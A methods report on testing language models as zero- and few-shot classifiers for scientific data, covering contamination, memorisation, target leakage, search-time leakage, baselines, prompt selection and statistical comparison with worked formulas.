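# Testing Language Models as Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Classifiers in Science: Leakage, Memorisation and Transfer Between Studies

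## What a correct label from an untrained model can mean

Zero-shot and few-shot classification are two ways of getting labels from a general-purpose language model without training it for the task. A researcher describes the task in ordinary words, adds the item to label, such as a trial abstract or a patient's record, and takes the model's answer as the label. This is useful because a conventional classifier learns from labelled examples, often many of them, and in medicine or genetics each label can take an expert's time. But the results can be hard to interpret, because a model can give the right label for reasons that wouldn't help it label the next patient or paper.

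### The model and the prompt

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, using its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training usually starts with a huge general collection of text and then moves to narrower material, such as questions with answers (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). A *frozen model* is a language model whose weights the researcher does not change for the task. The researcher contributes only through the prompt, the text that the model receives.

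A *zero-shot* prompt holds the task and the item to label, and no labelled examples. Here is one for an invented patient, number 412 in an invented public dataset:

> Predict whether this patient will develop diabetes within five years. Answer yes or no.
> Age = 47; body mass index = 34; fasting glucose = 119 mg/dl; mother had diabetes = yes. Answer:

A *few-shot* prompt also holds a small number of labelled examples, the *in-context examples*:

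> Predict whether this patient will develop diabetes within five years. Answer yes or no.
> Age = 29; body mass index = 22; fasting glucose = 84 mg/dl; mother had diabetes = no. Answer: no.
> Age = 61; body mass index = 31; fasting glucose = 121 mg/dl; mother had diabetes = no. Answer: yes.
> Age = 47; body mass index = 34; fasting glucose = 119 mg/dl; mother had diabetes = yes. Answer:

The weights stay the same in both cases. The examples are only more text to read.

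Much of the current work uses language models to sort scientific literature. In *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the inclusion criteria of six systematic reviews and asked it which abstracts qualified. On average, it identified relevant articles about as often as one human reviewer but accepted more irrelevant ones. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) did the same kind of sorting for 15 reviews of drug classes and found that few-shot prompts came close to conventional classifiers. In genetics, Queen, Zhang and Zou's *CGBENCH* (2025) had models read a paper about a genetic variant and label a given criterion for linking the variant to disease as "met" or "not met".

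### Why a held-out test set no longer settles the matter

Before training a conventional classifier, the researcher splits the labelled data, for example using 700 of 1,000 patients for training and holding out the other 300. Memorising the 700 doesn't help the classifier label the 300, so its accuracy on the 300 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further patients of the same kind. This works because the researcher knows all the data the classifier was trained on.

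A frozen model has already been trained on text that the researcher did not choose and usually cannot inspect. In their screening study, Aigner and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on 70% of each dataset and scored them, together with Llama, on the remaining 30%. The split kept the test data out of the classifiers' training, but it could not control what Meta had already used to train Llama, and five of the six datasets come from a public collection. The team says it cannot exclude that some of the abstracts, or the reviews themselves, were in Llama's training data. A published review normally lists the studies it included, so training on its text would also have exposed Llama to the labels.

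Having a model's weights does not help much in finding out what text it was trained on. A few non-profit groups, including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute, release training materials with their models, which researchers can at least search. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

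Overlap between training and test data can also distort comparisons between models. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a test of naming molluscs from photographs, includes a frozen model that matches images to text, which is not a language model but has the same problem. It named 88.0% of the photographs correctly, while the best of 23 models trained for the task averaged 84.4%. But two of the main sources of the frozen model's training images had also supplied part of the test data, and *ShellfishNet* leaves the result out of its ranking.

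*Contamination* means that test items, their labels or close copies were in the model's training data. *Memorisation* means that the model can reproduce or recognise specific training data. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues argue in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) that earlier exposure to a test item can spoil the test even if the model cannot recite the item.

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 a stretch of rows from a random place in a well-known public table of diabetes patients, and it could supply the next row word for word. Silvestri and colleagues later tested six open-weight models on the same table, using multiple-choice questions about its rows, and found no sign of memorisation. They warn that such a negative result is no evidence that a model never saw the data. Memorisation therefore has to be established for each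 combination of model and dataset, and failing to find it leaves contamination an open question.

### Six routes to one label

Suppose the model answers "yes" for patient 412, and the dataset agrees. There are at least six ways it could have got there.

The input may state the answer. If the row had one more column, "metformin started = yes", the model would only have to connect a common diabetes drug with diabetes. This is *target leakage*: the input contains the label, or something that would not be available when the label is really needed. A doctor trying to foresee diabetes does not yet have the later prescription. Models are very good at this. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, hid the label column among up to 60 others, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, found and copied it with hardly an error. (Some authors also say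 "leakage" when they mean contamination. Here target leakage concerns only what is in the input.)

The model may instead have memorised patient 412's row, including the outcome, from a file that people have copied into tutorials and code repositories for years. The four values in the prompt would then lead it to reproduce the outcome that follows them in the file.

A model can also give the correct label by recalling the dataset's patterns, or the paper that reported them, without having memorised the individual row. It may have no memory of patient 412 but have learned that nearly everyone in this file with a fasting glucose above 115 went on to develop diabetes, perhaps because of how one clinic chose its patients. Silvestri and colleagues saw something like this with the Titanic passenger list, another popular table. They shuffled each column separately, which destroys the real rows but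 keeps the overall spread of values. The models still filled in missing cells fairly well, so part of what they had retained was that overall spread.

Models also keep traces of papers, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. Average scores were about 0.35 to 0.40, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for blind guessing. However, the sample question on titles contains the title, so some of that score may come from copying. Remembering who wrote a paper is also very different from remembering what it found.

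*Domain knowledge* is the fourth route: general facts about a field that the model learned in training and that hold beyond the test dataset. Obesity, raised glucose and a diabetic parent all increase the risk of diabetes, in this dataset and outside it. Such knowledge can stand in for a modest number of labels. In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), the zero-shot model Qwen3-14B scored 0.714 over 32 tables, against 0.753 for a specialised table model that had seen 16 labelled examples from each. (The score is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

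Domain knowledge is hard to separate from memory of a dataset. A common approach is to replace the column names with numbers. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that this lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, with an average drop of about 20 percentage points across all 24. But a name like "fasting glucose" can cue both medical facts and a dataset seen in training, and the paper concedes that the test cannot rule out memorisation. The same ambiguity applies to the real diabetes table, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74% to 62% when Bordt and colleagues hid the names and rescaled the numbers. Their intensive-care table, on which accuracy fell from 69% to 55%, is more informative because they found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised it. The size of that drop is uncertain, since each figure has a standard error of five points, but domain knowledge is a good explanation for it because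 GPT-4 is unlikely to have remembered the rows.

A few-shot prompt adds a fifth route, which is to learn a rule from the in-context examples. In the prompt above, the person with a glucose of 84 stayed healthy and the person with 121 did not, so 119 looks like "yes". A model could work this out without knowing what glucose is. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 does learn in this way, but only from narrow tables. With two columns, its answers agreed about 91% of the time with simple methods that label a point by its nearest neighbours. With about 16 or more columns, it mostly did no better than always giving the most common label. The same model could pick out a leaked label among 60 columns, so high accuracy on a wide table of bare numbers is a reason to look for a leak.

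Finally, the model may infer the label from the evidence in the item. This requires domain knowledge, since nothing in the row explains why glucose matters, but the model must also use the row. This is easy to confuse with applying domain knowledge alone. For example, a model that answers "yes" for every patient with obesity is applying a true fact about diabetes but ignoring most of the row. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowledge recall, the correct use of textbook facts, from clinical reasoning, which combines the information about a particular patient. "Recall" here does not mean remembering test items.

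The routes can also combine, and the score does not separate them. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, makes the same criticism of standard tests, which record whether the model chose the right answer but not how it reached it.

### Which routes carry over to new data

Recalling patient 412 does not help a model classify a patient who arrived at a different hospital this morning. Target leakage does not help either, because the new patient has not yet received the prescription that would reveal the label. Patterns specific to the old dataset help only as far as the new hospital resembles the old one, and they can make predictions worse. For example, the cut-off at 115 may have come from how the first clinic chose its patients.

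Domain knowledge carries over between hospitals where the facts hold and the hospitals measure the same thing. A rule learned from in-context examples carries over if the examples came from patients like the new ones. That has to be tested, which is why transfer between studies is measured directly. Inference from the evidence is the most likely of the six to carry over, though errors in the knowledge it relies on will affect it.

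A correct label is hardest to interpret when the model has recalled a published finding. Human experts are expected to know the literature and use it. Remembering the right paper is likewise a success if the test is of whether a model can tell a doctor what is already known about a genetic variant. But a model that remembers the experts' published verdict on a paper, even a correct one, has not shown that it can read a new paper and judge its evidence.

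Claims about prediction need the strictest evidence. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether models could forecast the results of economic experiments from researchers' preregistered plans. A model that had memorised the results would not be forecasting them, so Vivalt used only papers whose findings first appeared after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which nothing entered its training data, and dropped those whose results had surfaced earlier in any form. The precaution was justified, because the models' self-reports indicated memory of some results from the excluded papers but none from the 39 that remained. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. If the experiments had dated from 2019, memorisation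 alone could have explained the same accuracy.

A model's answers can draw on a dataset's labels without the model having been trained on its rows. Suppose a paper reports that glucose above 115 predicted diabetes in a certain cohort, and the model recalls this finding. Applying it to patients elsewhere is ordinary science, but using it to classify the same cohort is circular, because those patients' outcomes went into the finding. Whether recall of a finding is legitimate therefore depends on what the researcher claims and on which patients the finding came from.

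### Reasoning as behaviour

Many papers say that a model "reasons" about its input. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor way to check this. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6 stated decision rules that its predictions did not follow, and Queen and colleagues found that models misread or invented results from a paper while still classifying its evidence correctly. This report therefore defines reasoning by behaviour. A model *reasons* from the evidence in an item if its label changes when the relevant evidence changes enough to change the right answer, and stays the same when irrelevant details change.

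To test the first condition, a researcher needs a *counterfactual input*, an item edited so that its correct label changes. The new label can be hard to establish. If a researcher lowers patient 412's glucose to 82, the risk goes down, but the edited patient doesn't exist, so there is no recorded outcome to use as the label. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write both versions of each case. Its 217 pairs cover maternal and child health, and in each pair a minimal change, such as a different symptom or a later onset, leads to a different diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82.0% of the original cases correctly but got both cases right in only 60.8% of pairs.

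About 15 points of that 21-point gap could come simply from requiring two correct answers, since a model that is right 82% of the time on unrelated cases would get two in a row right about 67% of the time. The study's main measure also counts any wrong answer on the edited case as a failure, but the informative failures are those in which the model repeats the old diagnosis after the evidence for it has been removed.

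*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes suitable edits for the second condition. The experimenters repeat a piece of evidence, reword it or insert irrelevant text while the correct diagnosis stays fixed, so a sound model should not change its answer. For patient 412, one could change the record number or reorder the columns. Stability alone proves little, because a model that answers "yes" for every patient is perfectly stable. The counterfactual cases are not enough on their own either, because a model that changes its answer at every edit would do well on them. A model therefore has to meet both conditions on the same items. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of evidence that the researcher edited. For example, a model that uses only glucose will pass every test in which the researcher changes glucose.

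## Planning the test: claim, model version, prompt, baselines and sample size

Suppose a frozen model labels 85 of 100 patient records correctly. A researcher might use that result to argue that the model labels this archive well, that it will do as well on new records from the same hospital, or that it will do as well on records from future studies. These claims need different test items and checks, so the researcher should settle on one before choosing a model or writing a prompt.

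### Three claims that one score might support

An archive is a fixed collection, such as 20,000 records that a team already holds. To test a claim about it, the team has experts label a random sample and compares the model's labels with theirs. Target leakage does little harm here because the team wants to sort existing records, not predict future outcomes. If every record has the column "metformin started", the model can use it. Memorisation also does little harm, provided it extends to the whole archive. It becomes a problem when the only labelled records were published years ago, because the model may have memorised the answers for those records but not for the rest.

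New items from the same source, such as next year's patients at the same hospital, are harder to classify because memorised rows and leaked labels will not help. The best test items are therefore recent, from after the training cutoff if possible, and they should contain only information the hospital will have when it needs the label.

A claim about how a model will perform in future studies has to be tested on several studies, because patients, instruments and labelling practices vary from one study to another. Even five thousand patients from one hospital can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. The prediction interval for a new study has to be based on the differences between the studies tested.

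*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns only the questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, which concerns all the similar questions that the test might have contained. Generalised accuracy has wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions even when the evidence for a difference on similar questions is weak.

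### Which model, exactly

A company can change the model it offers under a product name, so researchers should ask for a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and record it. The date also helps to establish the training cutoff, which is needed for some memorisation tests. But companies eventually withdraw old versions, and after that nobody can repeat a study that used them.

With open weights, the researcher can keep a copy of the model and rerun the test years later. Stoltz and colleagues recommend starting with small, open models largely for this reason. The test items also stay on the researcher's own computers, where no company can add them to its training data. The researcher can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, which companies often withhold. When Proboszcz and Cichosz ran their study of drug-class reviews, GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series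 that supplied these probabilities. But a small open model may fail at a task that a stronger one could do, so its failure is weak evidence about frozen models in general.

Even open-weight models can behave differently on different computers. Nine countries and the European Union give joint advice on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It warns that providers may serve the same model with a shorter input limit or with *quantisation*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Researchers who run a model themselves can also accidentally worsen its performance, for example by using a prompt format it was not trained on. The document recommends trying a few items first and comparing the results with published scores, then recording the provider, the settings and the version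 of the evaluation code. For some models, the record should also include the setting that controls how much computation they use for reasoning before they answer.

### Web search and other tools

A model with web search can look up the test's answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, examined the logs of three Perplexity search agents. On about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, the agents had retrieved a copy of the exam with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Across the tests in the study, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the team blocked the site, which lowers the score on a whole exam by only about half a percentage point. Blocking one site does not fully solve the problem, because papers, blogs and copies elsewhere can hold the same answers.

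Medical tests can be much more exposed, because exam-preparation sites copy them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the explicit answer to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian entrance exams, but to fewer than 3% of those from MedQA, which comes from US licensing exams.

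Finding the answer online does not always raise the score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, evidently because it had little room to improve. Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation from search at 4%. Turning search off does not remove contamination from training, which could have contributed to the 97%.

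Restricting the search to scholarly sources does not prevent leakage if the test came from those sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to draw on curated sources such as the biomedical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A test on published trial abstracts has the same weakness, because a search for an abstract can lead to the review that included or rejected the trial.

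The simplest policy is to switch off search and all other tools. If the claim is about a system that uses them, the researcher should log every query and every page the system opens, and check those pages for test items and labels.

### What the model receives and how it answers

Putting many items into one prompt saves money because the instructions are sent only once, but the answers may depend on one another. A patient's label might be affected by comparison with others in the list, or the labels might be skewed towards a plausible mixture of "yes" and "no". If the model skips one patient, every later label is matched to the wrong row. Researchers have tested the effect by varying the number of rows per query. One item per prompt is the safer default, and it matches how a doctor would use the model for a single patient.

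Reports should state how many items each prompt contained. Aigner and colleagues write that Llama classified abstracts in batches of 16, which could mean 16 abstracts in one prompt or 16 separate prompts processed in parallel. Batching normally means the second in the software they used.

The model can answer in free text, from which a program extracts the label, or the researcher can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. These probabilities give a graded score, so a team screening abstracts can lower the threshold to miss fewer relevant papers. Proboszcz and Cichosz compared five ways of getting an answer and found that next-word probabilities ranked the abstracts best. Scoring also takes less computation, but the model can't work through the evidence before answering, and small models can perform worse. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, switching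 from free text to scoring in zero-shot prompts lowered the average ranking score by 0.091 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 0.013 for Qwen3-14B.

That paper also uses a metric to avoid. A ranking score below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, and the paper subtracts every such score from 1, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6. A zero-shot user could not make this correction, because without labels they cannot tell that the ranking is reversed. With this correction, even a model that merely guesses would average above 0.5.

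Some answers will contain no valid label because the model refuses, hedges or reaches its output limit. The researcher needs to decide how to score these answers before seeing any. Dropping them inflates the score of a model that declines the hard cases. Proboszcz and Cichosz counted them as "no", the more common label in all 15 of their datasets. This made no difference to their results because invalid answers never exceeded 0.03%, but it would be a bad general rule. Only 2.2% of abstracts in their muscle relaxants dataset were relevant, so a model that refused every item would have scored 97.8% accuracy. Counting invalid answers as errors and reporting their number avoids this problem.

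### Choosing a prompt

The wording of a prompt can matter a good deal, and a prompt that works well on one topic may work badly on another, even within one kind of task. Proboszcz and Cichosz tried six prompts on their 15 reviews and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. Averaged over four models, the prompts scored between 0.131 and 0.164. Longer prompts had no clear advantage, but putting the question next to the abstract, rather than only in the general instructions, helped on nearly every dataset. The prompt with the best average was the worst of the six on the review of urinary incontinence, where it scored 0.042 and the best prompt scored 0.102.

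Researchers should not choose the prompt using the same items they use for the reported results. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests dividing the items into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. The absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 100 labelled items, this split would leave only 20 or 30 for the final score, which is too few for most purposes. With 1,000, a researcher could tune on 200 and keep 800 for the final score.

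The plan should also count the labels used for tuning. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites earlier work showing that few-shot results look too good when researchers choose the set-up with a large labelled development set. If researchers use 300 labelled items to choose a "zero-shot" prompt, any trained classifier in the comparison should get those labels as well.

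The choice of model and prompt can also change scientific conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. With the most capable models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those the human labels supported. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect.

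Yet prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in this risk that the team could explain. The two findings are compatible because no style of prompt reliably prevented errors, but a researcher with several prompts to choose from could nearly always find one that gave the answer they wanted. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

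### How accurate the labels are

Errors in the expert labels limit the accuracy that a test can measure. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%. More generally, suppose there are two possible labels, the model is truly right with probability *a*, and the recorded label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the model's errors. The measured accuracy is then

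> a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10 this comes to 86%, so a very good model looks mediocre.

Agreement between experts helps to estimate *e*, but it is not the same as the ceiling. If two experts each mislabel 10% of items independently, they will agree on only 82% of them (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), although a perfect model would score 90% against either expert's labels. In practice, experts tend to mislabel the same difficult items, so their agreement can make the labels look more accurate than they are.

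Experts can make many errors. For abstract screening, Aigner and colleagues use as their human reference a single reviewer who finds 86% of the relevant articles and correctly rejects 79% of the irrelevant ones. Reviews normally use two reviewers for this reason, and a test set likewise needs at least two experts who label independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the ceiling is 90%, and a model can reach 96% only by reproducing many of the experts' mistakes. A score that far above the ceiling is a warning that the model may have memorised the labels, that the input may reveal them, or that the model may share the experts' biases.

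### Baselines

An accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without a simpler method's accuracy for comparison. The majority baseline comes first because it needs no model and simply assigns every item to the most common class. In Aigner and colleagues' dataset on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 2.5% of the articles were relevant, so rejecting every article gives 97.5% accuracy but finds none of the relevant ones. With labels this uneven, researchers should report separately how many positives and how many negatives the model gets right.

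A keyword or threshold rule is a slightly stronger baseline. For trial abstracts it might be "include if the text names the drug and contains *randomised* or *placebo*", and for the diabetes table "answer yes if glucose is above 110". The researcher should write the rule from the task description, without looking at the test items, so that the rule and the prompt are based on the same information. If the rule scores 83% and the model 85%, there is little evidence that the model uses more than a few obvious words or values.

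The natural baseline for a few-shot prompt is a classical classifier trained on the same in-context examples. With five labelled patients, the classifier could give each new patient the label of the most similar of the five. If it matches the language model, the examples alone could explain the score. If the language model does much better, the extra accuracy must come from something else, such as domain knowledge, memorisation, or a leaked label that the classifier could not learn to use from only five examples.

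The baseline has to suit the type of data. *Do You Even Need More Data?* reports that on tables with free-text columns, zero-shot models beat a specialised table model that had 16 labelled examples. Some of that advantage may arise because the table model was designed for numbers and categories. A classifier based on word counts is a fairer baseline for text.

The baseline also has to be well tuned. Proboszcz and Cichosz measured how well each method ranked relevant abstracts above irrelevant ones. Random guessing would score about 0.19 on their data. Zero-shot prompts scored just over 0.4 and few-shot prompts nearly 0.5. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.5 with its default settings and 0.55 after tuning. If the default version had been the only baseline, the few-shot prompts would have looked almost as good. Weak baselines are common elsewhere too. Stoltz and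 colleagues cite a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than numerical methods, 60 of which had understated the performance of the numerical methods.

### How many labelled rows a trained model needs

The most informative baseline is a classifier trained on growing amounts of labelled data. Its error falls as labels are added, while the error of a frozen model with a given zero-shot prompt stays the same. The point where the two errors are equal shows how many labels the classifier needs to match the frozen model.

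Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, measured this crossover on 18 public tables of 303 to 53,940 rows, mostly business data with some medical and scientific data. In a graduate course, 126 students each tested three tables with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini. They gave each model rows in two formats, with either no examples or five, for a total of eight set-ups. Each set-up was scored on up to 100 test rows per table, and 16 to 29 students ran each combination of table and set-up.

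For the trained models, Ding used learning curves of the form error = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c*, where *N* is the number of labelled rows and *c* is the error that remains however many labels there are. If the frozen model's error is *e*, the crossover is at

> N* = (a / (e − c))<sup>1/b</sup>.

For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.15 and a frozen model error of *e* = 0.25, the trained model matches the frozen model at (1/0.10)² = 100 labelled rows. If *e* is below *c*, the trained model never matches it, however many rows are labelled.

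Ding compared each of 70 usable combinations of table and trained model with the best of the frozen model's eight set-ups. This favours the frozen model, since a real user would not know in advance which set-up was best. Even so, the trained model overtook the frozen model with the labels available in 86% of combinations (95% interval 76–94%), and in 40% it was already ahead at the smallest training size tested. When it moved ahead at a larger size, the median crossover was at 5.9% of the training set. Gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, won on every table except a synthetic one about employees leaving their jobs.

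With 80% of rows used for training, the 5.9% would be about 14 rows in the smallest table and 2,500 in the largest. For a typical business table, Ding advises collecting a few hundred labels and training a gradient-boosted model.

In-context examples did not close the gap. Going from zero to five examples lowered the error by a median of 0.062, but going from five to 20 lowered it little further. The fitted exponent *b* was 0.019 for in-context examples, so their curve was nearly flat, compared with about 0.5 for training.

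These results apply to small, cheap models. The students who also tried the full GPT-4.1 found that it beat the smaller two in roughly 85–90% of comparisons. Current models are much stronger still, so trained classifiers would probably need more labels to overtake them. The students also asked for a bare label, and Ding found that asking for a probability instead improved the ranking score by a median of 0.04. However, the tables are all well known, so contamination could have helped the language models. The benchmark is better evidence for the method than for any particular number of labels. For text, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* cites studies in which trained classifiers also tended to win once they had enough labels, though training on only a few examples was unstable.

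### Intervals and paired comparisons

With 85 correct out of 100, the true accuracy on similar items could be several points higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this. For an observed proportion *p* on *n* items, its limits are

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 85 out of 100 it runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, and for 850 out of 1,000 from 82.7% to 87.1%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down near the extremes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, that formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

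The interval assumes that the items are a random sample of whatever the claim is about. If the test includes every item in the archive, there is no sampling error, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and from variation between runs.

To compare two classifiers on the same items, it is wasteful to check whether their intervals overlap, because that ignores which items each one got right. The exact McNemar test uses only the *discordant* items, those that one classifier labelled correctly and the other did not. Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 right and model B gets 80:

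| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 75 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 5 | 10 |

The 85 items on which both models succeed or both fail do not help to tell them apart. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 discordant items would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or more heads in 15 tosses is 4,944/32,768, or 0.151. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives *p* = 0.30, so with 15 discordant items, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

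With the same proportions on 1,000 items, 100 discordant items favour A and 50 favour B, and *p* falls below 0.001. The difference is still five points, but the evidence for it is now strong.

On 100 items, a five-point difference can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even if all the discordant items favoured A, five to none, *p* would be 0.06. Researchers therefore need to plan the number of items. If two models differ by five points and exactly one of them is right on 15% of items, as here, the standard approximation gives about 470 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the exact test needs slightly more.

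### Distinct inputs, repeated runs and many attempts

These calculations assume that the items are independent, but the rows of a file may not be. Suppose the 1,000 items above were 100 items, each copied ten times. The test would give *p* below 0.001 when the correct value is 0.30. Exact copies are easy to remove, but other duplicates are harder to spot. Aigner and colleagues found 530 cases in which two entries in the same dataset shared a title or an identifier, including an article that had appeared twice under different PubMed numbers.

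A table with few columns can also yield far fewer distinct inputs than rows. If the prompt contains only sex and smoking status, each with two values, 1,000 patients produce only four different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has then made four decisions. The researcher should count distinct inputs after building the prompts, because leaving out columns or rounding numbers can make different rows identical.

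Samples from the same patient are distinct but not independent. For *n* samples, with *m* from each patient, the effective number is about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's successes on samples from the same patient. With 1,000 samples, ten per patient and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 182. A simple alternative is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole patients instead of single samples.

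Five runs on 100 patients give 500 answers but still only 100 items, so the researcher should average the answers for each patient before calculating an interval. Repeated runs are still worth doing because answers can vary. The *temperature* zero setting tells a model always to choose its most likely next word, but the International Network notes that answers can vary even then, for instance because of how the provider groups queries for processing. The amount of variation depends on the task. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about small tables and one about formal logic, on which models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, so more questions would improve that estimate more than repeats would. Repeats are more useful for the logic questions, where answers to the same question varied more.

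Results also vary between teams. Ding's students followed the same instructions with the same models and data, yet the standard deviation of their error measurements was typically about 15% of the average. One team cannot measure this variation from its own runs, which is a good reason to publish the code and the full prompts.

Finally, trying many prompts or models makes a lucky result likely. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors on 100 test items, the best would score about 86% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller, but avoiding it entirely requires scoring the chosen prompt or model on items that were not used to choose it.

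A researcher who wants to report several comparisons, and not just the winner, needs to correct the *p*-values. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one *p* below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method, which *Do You Even Need More Data?* applies to its five models, first compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on until one fails. For five models the thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The number of tests has to include any comparisons the researcher ran but left out of the report.

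## Checking whether the input gives the answer away

Before paying for thousands of queries, the researcher should check whether the prompt will contain the answer. A record may already include the diagnosis, and a title may state the trial's result. A held-out test set does not expose this kind of target leakage, because the leaked field is in the test rows too.

### The 2023 taxonomy and later additions

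Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that documented errors in scientific uses of machine learning. The papers covered 294 affected studies in 17 fields, and all 22 papers reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" for any link between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

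Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing the two sets together, selecting features using both, and leaving duplicates across them. Three come from a test set that does not match the scientific claim, because it predates the training data, shares patients with it, or is a biased sample. The eighth, target leakage, is the use of features that the model should not have. They do not divide this type further, since deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field. Instead, they ask researchers to justify every feature, or every group of similar features, on an information sheet of 21 questions.

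One of their examples is a study that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year and used blood-pressure drugs as a feature. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos had criticised the study in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021). The study followed good practice by testing its model on records from the following year, but testing on new records doesn't expose the leak if they include the same drug column.

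Some of the eight types of leakage change form when the model is frozen. Duplicates across training and test data become contamination, and choosing features on the test set becomes choosing prompts on it. Target leakage stays the same, but a language model can exploit it more easily because it needs no labelled rows to connect metformin with diabetes.

Kapoor and Narayanan have continued their survey, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026). Roth also measured the effects of several types of leakage, using 2,047 public tables. Rescaling the data before splitting them, a standard textbook error, changed the ranking score by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average. But Roth did not plant an illegitimate feature in any of the 29 experiments. Target leakage also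 has no typical size, because a column may reveal anything from none of the answer to all of it, so the researcher has to check the columns of each dataset.

### How the answer gets in

The input gives the answer away most plainly when it includes a field that was used to define the label. For example, if a study counted patients as diabetic when their HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over recent months) reached 6.5%, the HbA1c value in a patient's row determines the label. Sample names such as "T2D_014" can also reveal the label, and in some microbiome collections the metadata nearly determine it.

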